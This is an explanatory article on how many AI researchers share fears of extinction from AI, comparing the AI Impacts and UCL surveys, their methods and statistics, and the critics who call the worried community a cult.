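# How widely AI researchers share the fear of existential risk, and how the "AGI cult" label is used

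## What the dispute is about

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human control over the future. Some leading AI researchers take this risk seriously and others dismiss it. Their disagreement reached general politics in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning. By the autumn, people were arguing as much about how many researchers are worried, and whether they amount to a cult, as about the risk itself.

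Leading AI researchers disagree about the risk. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for the neural-network research behind today's AI. Hinton has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Bengio is also deeply concerned. LeCun isn't worried "at all", according to Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026).

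### Three claims that do not fit together

Some critics say that only a small ideological circle fears existential risk from AI. The technology executive Shyam Sankar (2026), in *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, described effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort, as "the unseen force driving AI safety discourse". Sankar likened its adherents to Lenin's vanguard, a small cadre that claims a special right to lead everyone else. Ben Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, attributed the reach of Coxon's warning to "an organized ideological group" that Coxon had belonged to before working at any lab. According to the summary accompanying Huxiu's *性、AI与末日浩劫* (2026), a Chinese translation of Duncan's *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (2026), the people who assess AI and the people they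 assess all belong to one core circle of 40 or 50 acquaintances.

Other critics say nearly the reverse, that the fear is the ruling belief of the whole industry trying to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work). The philosopher Émile Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, called Anthropic "basically an EA organization". The science writer Philip Ball argues in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that extinction is a story the AI industry has imposed on everybody else, helped by a myth of super-smart men whose technologies are beyond most people's comprehension. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry.

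Other critics say that advocates and surveys overstate how many researchers share the fear. They most often criticize a poll by the research group AI Impacts, in which half of 2,778 published AI researchers gave a probability of 5% or more to human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, from early 2024, collected the complaints. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), read the questions and declined to take part, saying that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Others pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from EA funders. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it matters whether most AI researchers see existential risk as a concern, and that at least one survey should ask.

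The small-circle claim and the captured-industry claim can both be true only if the circle is small but holds influential positions, and some writers say roughly this. Josh Marshall, in Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, finds rationalists (discussed below), effective altruists and longtermists (people who give great moral weight to the far future) "ubiquitous" both among AI's developers and among those sounding the alarm. This is a claim about who holds which posts, so counting how many AI researchers at large share the fear could not confirm or refute it.

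Another dispute is whether the warnings are sincere. In *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (2026), Ough reports that Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, called the September uproar a "psy op". The sceptics in Ough's account suspect a commercial motive. They think frightened voters will push for regulation, and that rules the big labs have helped to shape would keep out smaller competitors. People at the labs could benefit in this way and still believe the warnings. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (work on making AI systems do what people intend), wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". LeCun, who is critical of the warnings, thinks they hurt business and calls them "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine".

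### The communities behind the argument

The rationalist community grew up around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and LessWrong, a blog and forum that dates from 2009. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000. Rationalists try to reason better by using probability theory and paying close attention to their own biases. Many of them concluded that a well-trained mind can do the most good by working on AI, as a timeline by Globaia records.

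Effective altruism began in Oxford at about the same time, among philosophers who wanted people to give more to charity and to choose their charities based on evidence. Its best-known early cause was global poverty. It has since focused increasingly on AI, which it treats as a threat comparable to nuclear war, and it brings money that the rationalists mostly lacked. Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy, gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Another funder of this work, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, gets some of its money from Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype. Moskovitz and Tallinn have also both invested in Anthropic, which is one reason the critics' two pictures often overlap.

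The AI safety community is the wider set of researchers, organisations and funders whose main concern is catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* describes it as "small but influential". Many of its members are rationalists or effective altruists or both, and the three groups share forums, donors and employers, but they are not the same group. Hinton made his name in neural networks and left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about AI's dangers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has attended EA events but denies being an adherent. Connor Williams (2026) attacks EA from the opposite side to Sankar in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, arguing that it is too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI.

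"AGI cult" is one of several overlapping labels for these people, and critics who say "cult" don't always mean the same group. Torres calls EA as a whole, an international charity movement with ties to a leading AI company, "a dangerous cult". SE Gyges, in *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California* (2026), means the rationalists around Yudkowsky, a social scene in Berkeley, and treats everybody else in AI safety as a smokescreen for them. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, talks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials; Trump himself uses the word "hoax". Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined TESCREAL, an acronym for seven ideologies that they say drive the pursuit of AGI. The most common label is "doomer", a usually dismissive name for someone who thinks AI catastrophe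 is likely or deserves priority. Many people called doomers would rather be called advocates for AI safety.

### What it means to share the view

Much of the argument over numbers turns on a loose verb. A researcher who "shares the fear" might be doing any of five things:

- thinking that an AI catastrophe is possible
- giving it at least some stated probability, say 5% or 10%
- ranking it as the top worry about AI, above things like discrimination, surveillance or lost jobs
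- wanting research on how to prevent it
- wanting AI development slowed

Marta, an invented researcher, trains models to read medical scans at a university. She can't rule out an AI catastrophe, and when a pollster asks for a number, she answers 5%. She worries more about hospitals buying systems that misread the scans of patients unlike those in the training data. She supports more public funding for research on controlling advanced AI but opposes a slowdown, because she thinks her own tools will save lives. An advocate who counts everyone at 5% or above as worried would include Marta, but a campaigner collecting signatures for a pause wouldn't get hers. Both could report their totals honestly and reach opposite conclusions about what people like her believe.

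Accepting one of the five doesn't commit a person to the others, either. Someone who puts the odds of extinction at 1% may still rank it as the top concern because so much is at stake. People may also want AI slowed to protect jobs even if they think the idea of extinction is absurd.

The same survey of AI experts can be cited to show that they are alarmed or that they are calm. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics. 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both. Asked how fast to build AGI, 23% chose as fast as possible, 28% chose soon, 42% chose "eventually, but not soon", and 7% chose never.

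The psychologist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, sees many real risks in AI, some already causing harm, but rejects the idea that it will wipe out humanity by 2030. Steven Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, also distinguishes AI safety from AI doom. He argues against the blogger Scott Alexander, who has put the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three.

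Figures like Alexander's are called p(doom), meaning a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. They range from practically zero for LeCun to 99% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, but they are hard to compare because they don't all cover the same outcome or period. Hubinger's "over 10%" is for human extinction within ten years. Hinton's 10% to 20% is also for extinction, but Axios gives no date for it. Amodei's 25% is for things going "really, really badly", which could fall well short of extinction. Axios also points out that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for not knowing, whereas outsiders interpret it as something like the failure rate of an aircraft.

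It is also unclear whether people act on the probabilities they give. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised a puzzle about machine learning researchers: half of them seemed to put the chance of existential catastrophe at 10% or more, yet they publicly showed far less concern than one would expect. A reader doubted that the survey data supported this, and that people who enter a probability in a survey mean it as their considered view. If that's right, the second item on the list is weaker evidence of belief than its precision suggests.

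Definitions of AGI also vary. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while a leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined it by whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI*. Field told survey respondents to think of AI that does science better than the best human scientists. Systems that meet these definitions may arrive years apart. Opinions about AGI also go out of date. In Field's survey, published in January 2025, 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. By September 2026, OpenAI's leaders and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia were openly invoking its arrival, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported.

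### Who counts as an AI researcher

Even if everyone agreed on the question, the answer would depend on who was asked. There is no licence or register for AI researchers, so each pollster has to decide who counts as one.

Surveys of AI researchers usually sample people who publish at the big AI conferences, because anyone can compile the list from the published papers. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people, most of them conference authors. Such a list leaves out engineers who don't publish, and it depends on which conferences are chosen. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that AI Impacts had left out the two main venues for AI ethics, where more people might be expected to put present harms ahead of extinction.

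A pollster could survey a broader group: everyone who posts AI papers on arXiv, the open repository where much of the field's work first appears. This would include people who only apply AI to another science and students who have posted one paper. The membership list of a learned society such as AAAI is more clearly defined, but it probably overrepresents established academics and underrepresents the people who train the largest models.

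Those people work at the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They see models that nobody outside has seen, and they may own shares in the company. Outsiders have no staff list to sample from, so much of what the public knows about employees' beliefs comes from individuals who choose to speak. Marcus thinks Coxon, who spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, can testify to views that are common there but "presumably not universal". Ball doubts that building AI makes anyone an authority on human extinction.

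Safety specialists know the arguments for existential risk best, but many of them entered the field because they already feared a catastrophe, so it is unsurprising when a survey finds that they fear one. Non-response can skew the results further. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, an older poll, went to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk and received 44 responses, and its organiser warned that people's views might have affected whether they replied.

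Field's survey suggests how much the result depends on who is surveyed. Respondents rated the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Industry professionals averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57. There were only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme, so the exact gap means little, but it is very large. The whole sample averaged 3.13, slightly above the midpoint. If Field had recruited only academics and safety researchers, in equal numbers and with the same opinions, the average would have been 2.42, and the main finding would have been that experts disagree that the risks are overstated.

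## Surveys that ask how likely a catastrophe is

The AI Impacts poll that critics accuse of exaggeration is part of a series, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Katja Grace has led the survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with almost the same questions each time. She replied to the critics one by one in *FAQ* (Grace, 2025). The most recent wave with published results is from October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT launched.

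### How the survey works

The team starts from published papers, so nobody has to judge who is an expert. In 2016 and 2022 it took its names from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, and included everyone who had published in any of the six the year before, which gave about 21,800 names. It found e-mail addresses for 20,066 of them, but 1,607 didn't work. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 replied, a response rate of 15%. In 2022, 738 people replied from a smaller pool, a rate of 17%. Grace says only that the 2016 rate was "somewhat higher".

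*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, October 2025) describes how the survey team tried to avoid attracting only people who worry about AI. The invitation gave the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. Researchers first got a notice that a survey was coming, then the invitation, then at least four reminders. The team also offered them $50, or a charity donation of the same amount, for about 15 minutes' work. In an earlier pilot with two groups, the group offered payment replied much more often.

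Software gives each person a random selection of the questions and, where a question exists in several versions, one version at random. This keeps the survey short and reveals framing effects, which are differences in answers caused by wording rather than opinion. Two large random groups should hold much the same views, so if their answers differ, the wording is the likely reason.

Only 655 people answered a question about extinction within the next 100 years because the other three-quarters of respondents were randomly assigned a different version. Some readers have mistaken this for a refusal to answer. On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it.

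### What researchers answered in 2023

The team asked respondents about extinction twice. It told everyone to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

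At the end of the survey, each person got one of three more direct questions, which didn't include that assumption. All three began "What probability do you put on" and named the same outcome: "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differed in the cause and in the time limit. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of the same paper, gave the results:

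| What the question was about | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" causing that outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "future AI advances" causing it "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| The earlier question: an "extremely bad" long-run outcome | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

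Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. On the earlier question, 58% gave at least 5%. Marta, the invented researcher who answers 5%, would be among the 58% but not the 38%.

Most of these respondents (68%) thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Based on these answers, it is fair to say both that most AI researchers expect AI to turn out well and that most see a real chance of disaster.

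Other answers were also mixed. Seventy percent of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016, though the survey's definition of safety research was broad enough to include work on making algorithms easier to interpret. Of the 671 respondents asked how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, 55% said "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". Among eleven scenarios for the next thirty years, the spread of false information ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, and a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked seventh.

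Researchers didn't become more alarmed between 2022 and 2023, even though they came to expect powerful AI much sooner. Their combined forecast in 2022 gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of being feasible by 2060, and a year later the date was 2047. Yet the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Answers to the direct questions hardly changed. The median for an extremely bad outcome has been 5% in every published wave since 2016. If researchers were repeating the news, their estimates should have risen in a year that brought ChatGPT and two widely publicised open letters about AI's dangers.

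### Why the mean is three times the median

The most quoted direct question has a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Both figures are correct, so people can cite the median to make the risk look small or the mean to make it look large.

Suppose ten researchers give these answers, in per cent:

0, 0, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 10, 50, 85

The median is the middle of the list, which with ten answers is halfway between the fifth and the sixth. Both are 5%, so the median is 5%. The mean is the sum of the answers, 162, divided by ten, or 16.2%. The last two people account for 135 of the 162 points. If the most worried person had said 15% instead of 85%, the mean would drop to 9.2% and the median would still be 5%.

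Eight of the ten researchers in this group put the risk below 16%, so it would be misleading to call that figure typical. But the median doesn't show that the other two think disaster is at least as likely as not. In the real survey, at least a quarter of the respondents must have answered 19% or more. The preprint gives the distance between the lower and upper quartiles (the answers a quarter and three-quarters of the way up the list) as 19 percentage points, and the lower quartile can't be below zero.

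The median can also mislead, because people like round numbers. Many answers pile up at 5% and 10%, and few fall in between. On the first direct question, 47% of respondents gave 10% or more, and the median was 5%. On the second, which mentioned a loss of control, 51% did, and the median was 10%. The median doubled even though the share answering 10% or more rose by only about four percentage points. The share of people above a stated threshold is usually a better guide to how widely researchers hold a view than either kind of average.

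### Who did not answer

Only 15% of the researchers replied, so the survey could be badly wrong if the other 85% think differently. This is called non-response bias, and Thomas Dietterich's refusal to take part is a documented example. If many other sceptics refused while worried researchers took part eagerly, the results would exaggerate how worried researchers are.

A 15% response rate isn't unusual for this kind of survey. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, and an expected rate of about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. They also report that O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London, who criticise questions that ask for probabilities, got 4% in a larger survey of AI researchers. But a survey with a normal response rate can still be biased, so the other checks by Grace's team matter more.

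Sceptics may have started the survey and given up when they saw what it was about. This can't have mattered much in 2023, because 95% of the people who answered any questions reached the end. Grace calculates that even if the least worried 5% had dropped out and another 5% had skipped the direct question, the medians would still be 5%. This argument is weaker for 2022, when only 73% finished. Another 492 people opened the 2023 survey and left without answering any questions. They saw at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction.

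The team also compared public information about 369 people who had answered and 589 who hadn't. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as researchers in general. That fits Margaret Mitchell's suspicion, which she shared with Scientific American, that such surveys attract junior people and people who are "keen to have their voices heard".

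These differences matter less than one might expect. Academics and industry researchers both gave a median of 5% on the direct questions. Among authors with at least 1,000 citations, 59% gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 5% or more, compared with 58% of all respondents. The share was lower, at 48%, among people with at least 20 years in their field. Researchers in Asia were also less likely to reply, but respondents who had graduated there gave a median of 10%, so their absence would make the result too low.

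Such a comparison can show whether the respondents resemble their colleagues in traits such as age, country and number of citations, but not whether they hold similar views. Two professors who match on all these traits may disagree completely about extinction, and perhaps only one of them would spend fifteen minutes on a survey about it.

A better check is to look at respondents with no particular interest in the subject. The team asked how much thought people had previously given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose "a great deal", which the questionnaire explained as having a particular interest in the subject. Safety researchers would presumably choose that answer, so they can't have made up much more than a tenth of the sample. The 5% median on the direct questions doesn't depend on the people who had thought most about the subject, because it was still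 5% among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little". Among those who had given it a lot or a great deal of thought, the median was 9%. They may have become more worried by thinking about the risk, or they may have thought about it because they were already worried.

This rules out the idea that a group of people strongly worried about AI produced the headline figure, but not a milder bias in which people who find the subject silly stay away. Grace has a little evidence on that from 2024, when the team gave people a link where they could explain why they weren't taking part. Twelve people out of tens of thousands used it, and two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, including attention to "long-term" risks at the expense of "systemic problems".

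About 1,560 respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Even on the unrealistic assumption that every researcher who didn't answer would have said zero, those 1,560 would be about one in twelve of the researchers with working addresses. They are also far more people than a circle of 40 or 50 acquaintances.

The evidence that a large minority of AI researchers give at least 5% is much stronger than the evidence that most do. In the survey, 58% of respondents gave at least 5%, but the response rate was only 15%. If the share among non-respondents were below about 49%, the share in the whole group would be less than half, and a survey with such a low response rate could easily be wrong by that much. If non-respondents were only half as likely as respondents to give 5% or more, the share in the whole group would be about a third.

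Respondents from the venues AI Impacts added in 2023 had much the same opinions as those from the original two. None of the new venues specialised in ethics, though, so Mitchell's objection about the missing ethics conferences still applies.

The complaint about funding is that Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the 2023 wave. Grace replies that money for this kind of research has been easy to find, so there is little need to please anyone, and that much of it was spent on paying respondents, in order to reduce bias. The team also registered its analysis in advance and published the questions and anonymised data, so critics can check the calculations. The funders' interests may still have influenced which questions seemed worth asking, and checking the answers can't settle whether they did.

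### How much a stated 5% can bear

Even if the right people answered, their answers might not mean much. Dietterich complained that some questions told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. His objection applies to the question with five outcomes, but the three direct questions didn't make that assumption, and more people answered those with 10% or more. The order of the questions may still have affected the answers, since everybody had seen extinction given as an example of a bad outcome before reaching the direct questions.

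Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. He told Scientific American that the survey encouraged "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying how it would happen. The results give his complaint some support. One of the direct questions does name a cause, the human inability to control advanced AI. Naming a cause should lower the probability or leave it the same, just as dying in a plane crash caused by fog can't be more likely than dying in a plane crash. Yet the mean was higher for the question that named the cause, 19.4% against 16.2%. With groups this large, chance alone would produce such a gap less than once in a hundred times. The 2022 survey had the same pattern, 20.5% against 15.7%. Respondents seem to have found the outcome more likely when the question gave them part of a story, so it's doubtful that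 they were reporting a precise figure they already had in mind.

The answers about automation are much less consistent. Respondents gave an even chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but for every *occupation* the date was 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so it's hard to see how the second date could be about 70 years later. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody necessarily contradicted themselves, but random groups shouldn't differ by that much.

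A smaller change of format also had a large effect. The team gave some respondents certain dates and asked how likely the task milestone was by each one. They gave others certain probabilities and asked how many years it would take for the milestone to become that likely. The estimated date for a 50% chance was 34 years away with the first format and 17 years away with the second.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap between the forecasts for tasks and for occupations. They note that only the tasks question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and that people who answered the occupations question had just been thinking about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon. They accept that such framing effects are evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts, and that their respondents are experts in AI, not forecasting.

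Grace argues that the survey is useful even if the forecasts are poor. People have often said that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, which would be reassuring if it were true, and Grace says that asking the researchers shows it isn't. This is a good reply on the question of how widely researchers share the fear, because a bad forecaster can still honestly report being worried. But it works only if researchers have a reasonably settled opinion to report. The medians for the four extinction questions all lie between 5% and 10%, and Grace takes this as a sign of a robust finding. It's not a very demanding test, though, because the three direct questions differ by only a few words. The two questions about automation framed the same event in different ways and got very different answers.

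Another worry is that people who aren't used to thinking in probabilities write 5% when they mean something tiny. Karger and colleagues (2023) found that college graduates gave estimates nearly a million times lower when they first saw the odds of other rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and had to answer as "1 in X". Grace thinks this is unlikely to explain the AI Impacts results, because somebody who believes the chance is one in a million and feels obliged to enter a whole number would surely choose 0 or 1, not 5. That seems right, though some people could still be writing 5% because they don't know.

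The direct questions combine human extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so a person who expects humanity to survive under the control of machines could give a high figure. Grace acknowledges that nobody knows how the probability divides between the two, and that some respondents wrote in other disasters they had in mind. The survey therefore doesn't support the wording of news stories in January 2024, which said that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

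### Smaller polls and self-selected groups

Other surveys of technical researchers have found less concern. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked researchers with papers at NeurIPS or ICML about the same five outcomes. They contacted 2,652 people, of whom 524 took part, and the median probability given to "extremely bad" was 2%. In 2023, the Generation Lab polled 216 computer science professors and found that 72% were somewhat or extremely optimistic about where we will end up with AI, while 17% were pessimistic. AI Impacts found similar optimism, but the professors didn't have to estimate the probability of the worst case.

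The 2022 NLP Community Metasurvey, by Michael and colleagues, is often cited for the opposite side of the argument. It surveyed people who publish at conferences on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Grace and colleagues report that 36% agreed and 64% disagreed that decisions made by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". The survey had 327 participants from a target population of 6,323, so non-response is a bigger problem than in the AI Impacts survey.

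Only 36% found a nuclear-scale disaster plausible, while 58% of AI Impacts' respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome like extinction. This may seem odd, because a nuclear war might well leave survivors, so a disaster on that scale should be easier to believe in. Part of the difference may come from the samples. But "plausible" doesn't specify a probability, and many people who would give an event a 5% chance might not call it plausible. The statement was also narrower, since it covered only this century and only decisions made by the AI systems themselves, which seems to exclude a person using AI to design a virus. Researchers will often look less worried when asked whether they agree with a statement than when asked for a percentage.

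Groups that gather because they are interested in the risk give far higher estimates. Before a public event at Harvard, audience members answered a question almost identical to AI Impacts' first direct one. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5% and a median in the 40% to 60% range. Self-selection is one likely reason. The audience was also a different kind of group from the conference authors, the wording differed slightly, people chose from ranges instead of entering a number, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys.

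Leaders of the AI safety community also give higher estimates than the field as a whole. In February 2026, the organisers of an upcoming summit on existential risk asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The 59 who allowed publication of their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The closest question in AI Impacts' survey of conference authors, which asked about the next 100 years, had a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%. The lowest answer at the summit was also 5%.

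The summit's respondents were a small group whom the organisers had invited for their work on existential risk, and some people in the AI safety community complained that one school of thought was overrepresented. Even so, their estimates ranged from 5% to 95%. Some respondents said that most of their figure was for disempowerment, and one put extinction itself below 10%. When the organisers asked where the community should direct more effort, 43 of the 59 chose the danger of people using AI to seize power. On average, respondents leaned slightly towards putting less effort into the danger of AI itself taking over, the scenario most critics have in mind when they talk about doomers.

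More recent evidence on ordinary AI researchers is scarce. Grace wrote in October 2025 that results from the 2024 wave were "coming soon", but the AI Impacts blog still listed none in May 2026. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a new survey wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, AI Impacts had asked which pace of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. Of the respondents, 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current one and 39% a faster one. The questions differ too much to show how far opinion has moved, but it would be unwise to quote the 2023 survey as evidence of what AI researchers think today.

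## Surveys that ask what researchers worry about and want done

A survey that asks for the probability of extinction makes every respondent think about extinction, even those who would never have raised the subject. In 2024 a team at University College London (UCL) instead asked AI researchers an open-ended question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only about 3% of those who answered wrote about existential risk.

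*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) presents this as a corrective to the prominence of existential risk in the media and in policy. It also criticises AI Impacts for asking researchers for a probability. It argues that doing so treats them as if they had special access to the future, and hides how varied and uncertain their opinions are. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who did most of the work of sorting the answers, replies to the title question with "Our survey suggests not".

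### How the UCL survey worked

The team built its list from 43,325 papers submitted to arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024 in four categories: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision and language. These papers had 165,226 different authors. The team opened the survey on 20 June 2024 and e-mailed 99,516 of these authors, chosen at random. It sent two reminders, offered no payment and closed the survey on 22 July.

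O'Donovan and colleagues report a 7.6% response rate for the UCL survey, counting all 7,595 people who started it. Only 5,318 finished, or 5.3% of those invited. The team analysed only the 4,260 completed surveys with a recorded consent, which lowers the rate to 4.3%. AI Impacts, which paid its respondents and reminded them more often, got 15% the year before. About 30% of the people who started the UCL survey gave up before the end, compared with only 5% of those who answered anything in AI Impacts' survey.

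Anyone who distrusts AI Impacts' results because of non-response therefore has more reason to distrust UCL's. It is hard to say whether non-response would make the UCL survey overstate or understate researchers' fears. Researchers tired of hearing about extinction may have welcomed a survey on other subjects, or people with strong fears may have been the keenest to describe them. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people who like answering such questions are unlikely to represent the field perfectly.

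The respondents worked in 92 countries, with 25% in the United States, 11% in the United Kingdom and 8% in China. The survey was only in English. Of the respondents, 71% had PhDs and 75% said their jobs mostly involved AI. Because arXiv's categories are broad, the sample also included scientists who apply AI to other fields and social scientists who study it. Some 77% worked in universities or research organisations and the other 23% in industry or government, so the survey provides little evidence about the frontier labs.

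The blank box got 3,718 answers. The team first tried software that groups texts by topic, but it didn't help, so they sorted the answers by hand. One researcher read a tenth of them and drew up 65 categories. After discussion, the team settled on 51 and assigned each answer to as many as three of them. Karanam acknowledges that this involved subjective judgement.

### What worried researchers most

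No single worry dominated. The most common one, malicious use, appeared in little more than a tenth of the answers. The table gives the seven most common categories and some others that matter to the dispute:

| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use (deliberate harm by criminals or members of the public) | 10.6% |
| Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
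| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| The public's misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| General effects on society | 5.2% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control (whether AI follows human values and stays under control) | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Environmental harm | 1.3% |

Existential risk ranked sixteenth among researchers' main worries, named by about 126 people. More researchers worried chiefly that others exaggerate what AI can do.

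The figure seems less like a dismissal of existential risk when compared with the figures for other worries. Critics of effective altruism, according to Scientific American, say its preoccupation with speculative futures distracts society from present harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Yet researchers named bias and privacy as their main worry only slightly more often than existential risk. With so many possible answers, almost any particular worry gets a small share.

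The 3.4% also depends on how the team divided its categories. AI Impacts combined extinction with permanent disempowerment, but the UCL team had separate categories for existential risk, for alignment and control, and for disempowerment (1.0%). It also had categories for the development of superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%) and for unspecified fears about safety (1.6%). Its example of an unspecified fear is a researcher's comment that AGI is approaching and "we are not ready in terms of safety". That researcher might well have had a catastrophe in mind.

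These five categories add up to 12%, which is a generous upper limit because some answers belong to more than one category and others have little to do with catastrophe, such as one that simply called AGI the most interesting worry. Existential risk together with alignment and control makes up at most 7.4%, about the same as jobs. Merging categories also raises the share for other worries. Nearly a quarter of all answers mentioned at least one of malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use. However the answers are grouped, most researchers in the summer of 2024 were mainly worried about something other than a loss of control or extinction.

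### How one person can give both answers

Suppose Marta, the invented researcher, answers both surveys honestly and doesn't change her mind in between. She gives AI Impacts her 5%, and in UCL's blank box she writes about hospitals buying systems that misread some patients' scans. The UCL team files that answer under bias or performance.

If a hundred researchers all thought like Marta, AI Impacts would report a median of 5% and UCL would report that nobody was most worried about existential risk. The first result is the probability of a single danger, while the second counts only each researcher's top worry and doesn't show what came second or how close it was.

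Besides the blank box, the UCL survey gave respondents a list of harms and let them tick as many as they liked. According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025), 77% ticked misinformation and 65% ticked the use of personal data without consent. In the blank box, 8.8% wrote about misinformation and 4.0% about privacy. Many respondents who didn't write about privacy were still concerned about it, so the 3.4% who wrote about existential risk can't be read as the share who worry about it. The blank-box answers don't show whether a majority would have ticked extinction if it had been on the list.

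Where the two surveys overlap, they agree rather well, since misinformation also came first among the scenarios that AI Impacts asked about.

A serious objection to excusing Marta is that she may not really believe her 5%. The world has about eight billion people, so a 5% chance that AI kills everyone means 400 million deaths on average, far more than misread scans could cause. If she did believe it, it seems extinction would have to be her greatest worry, which it isn't.

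But people don't usually rank their worries by multiplying probabilities by deaths. Someone with a one-in-twenty chance of inheriting a fatal illness can honestly say she worries most about this month's rent, because it is due now and she can do something about it. Marta knows a lot about scanners and sees them go wrong. But her 5% may refer to a disaster she expects long after her death, if at all, because AI Impacts' most quoted question had no time limit.

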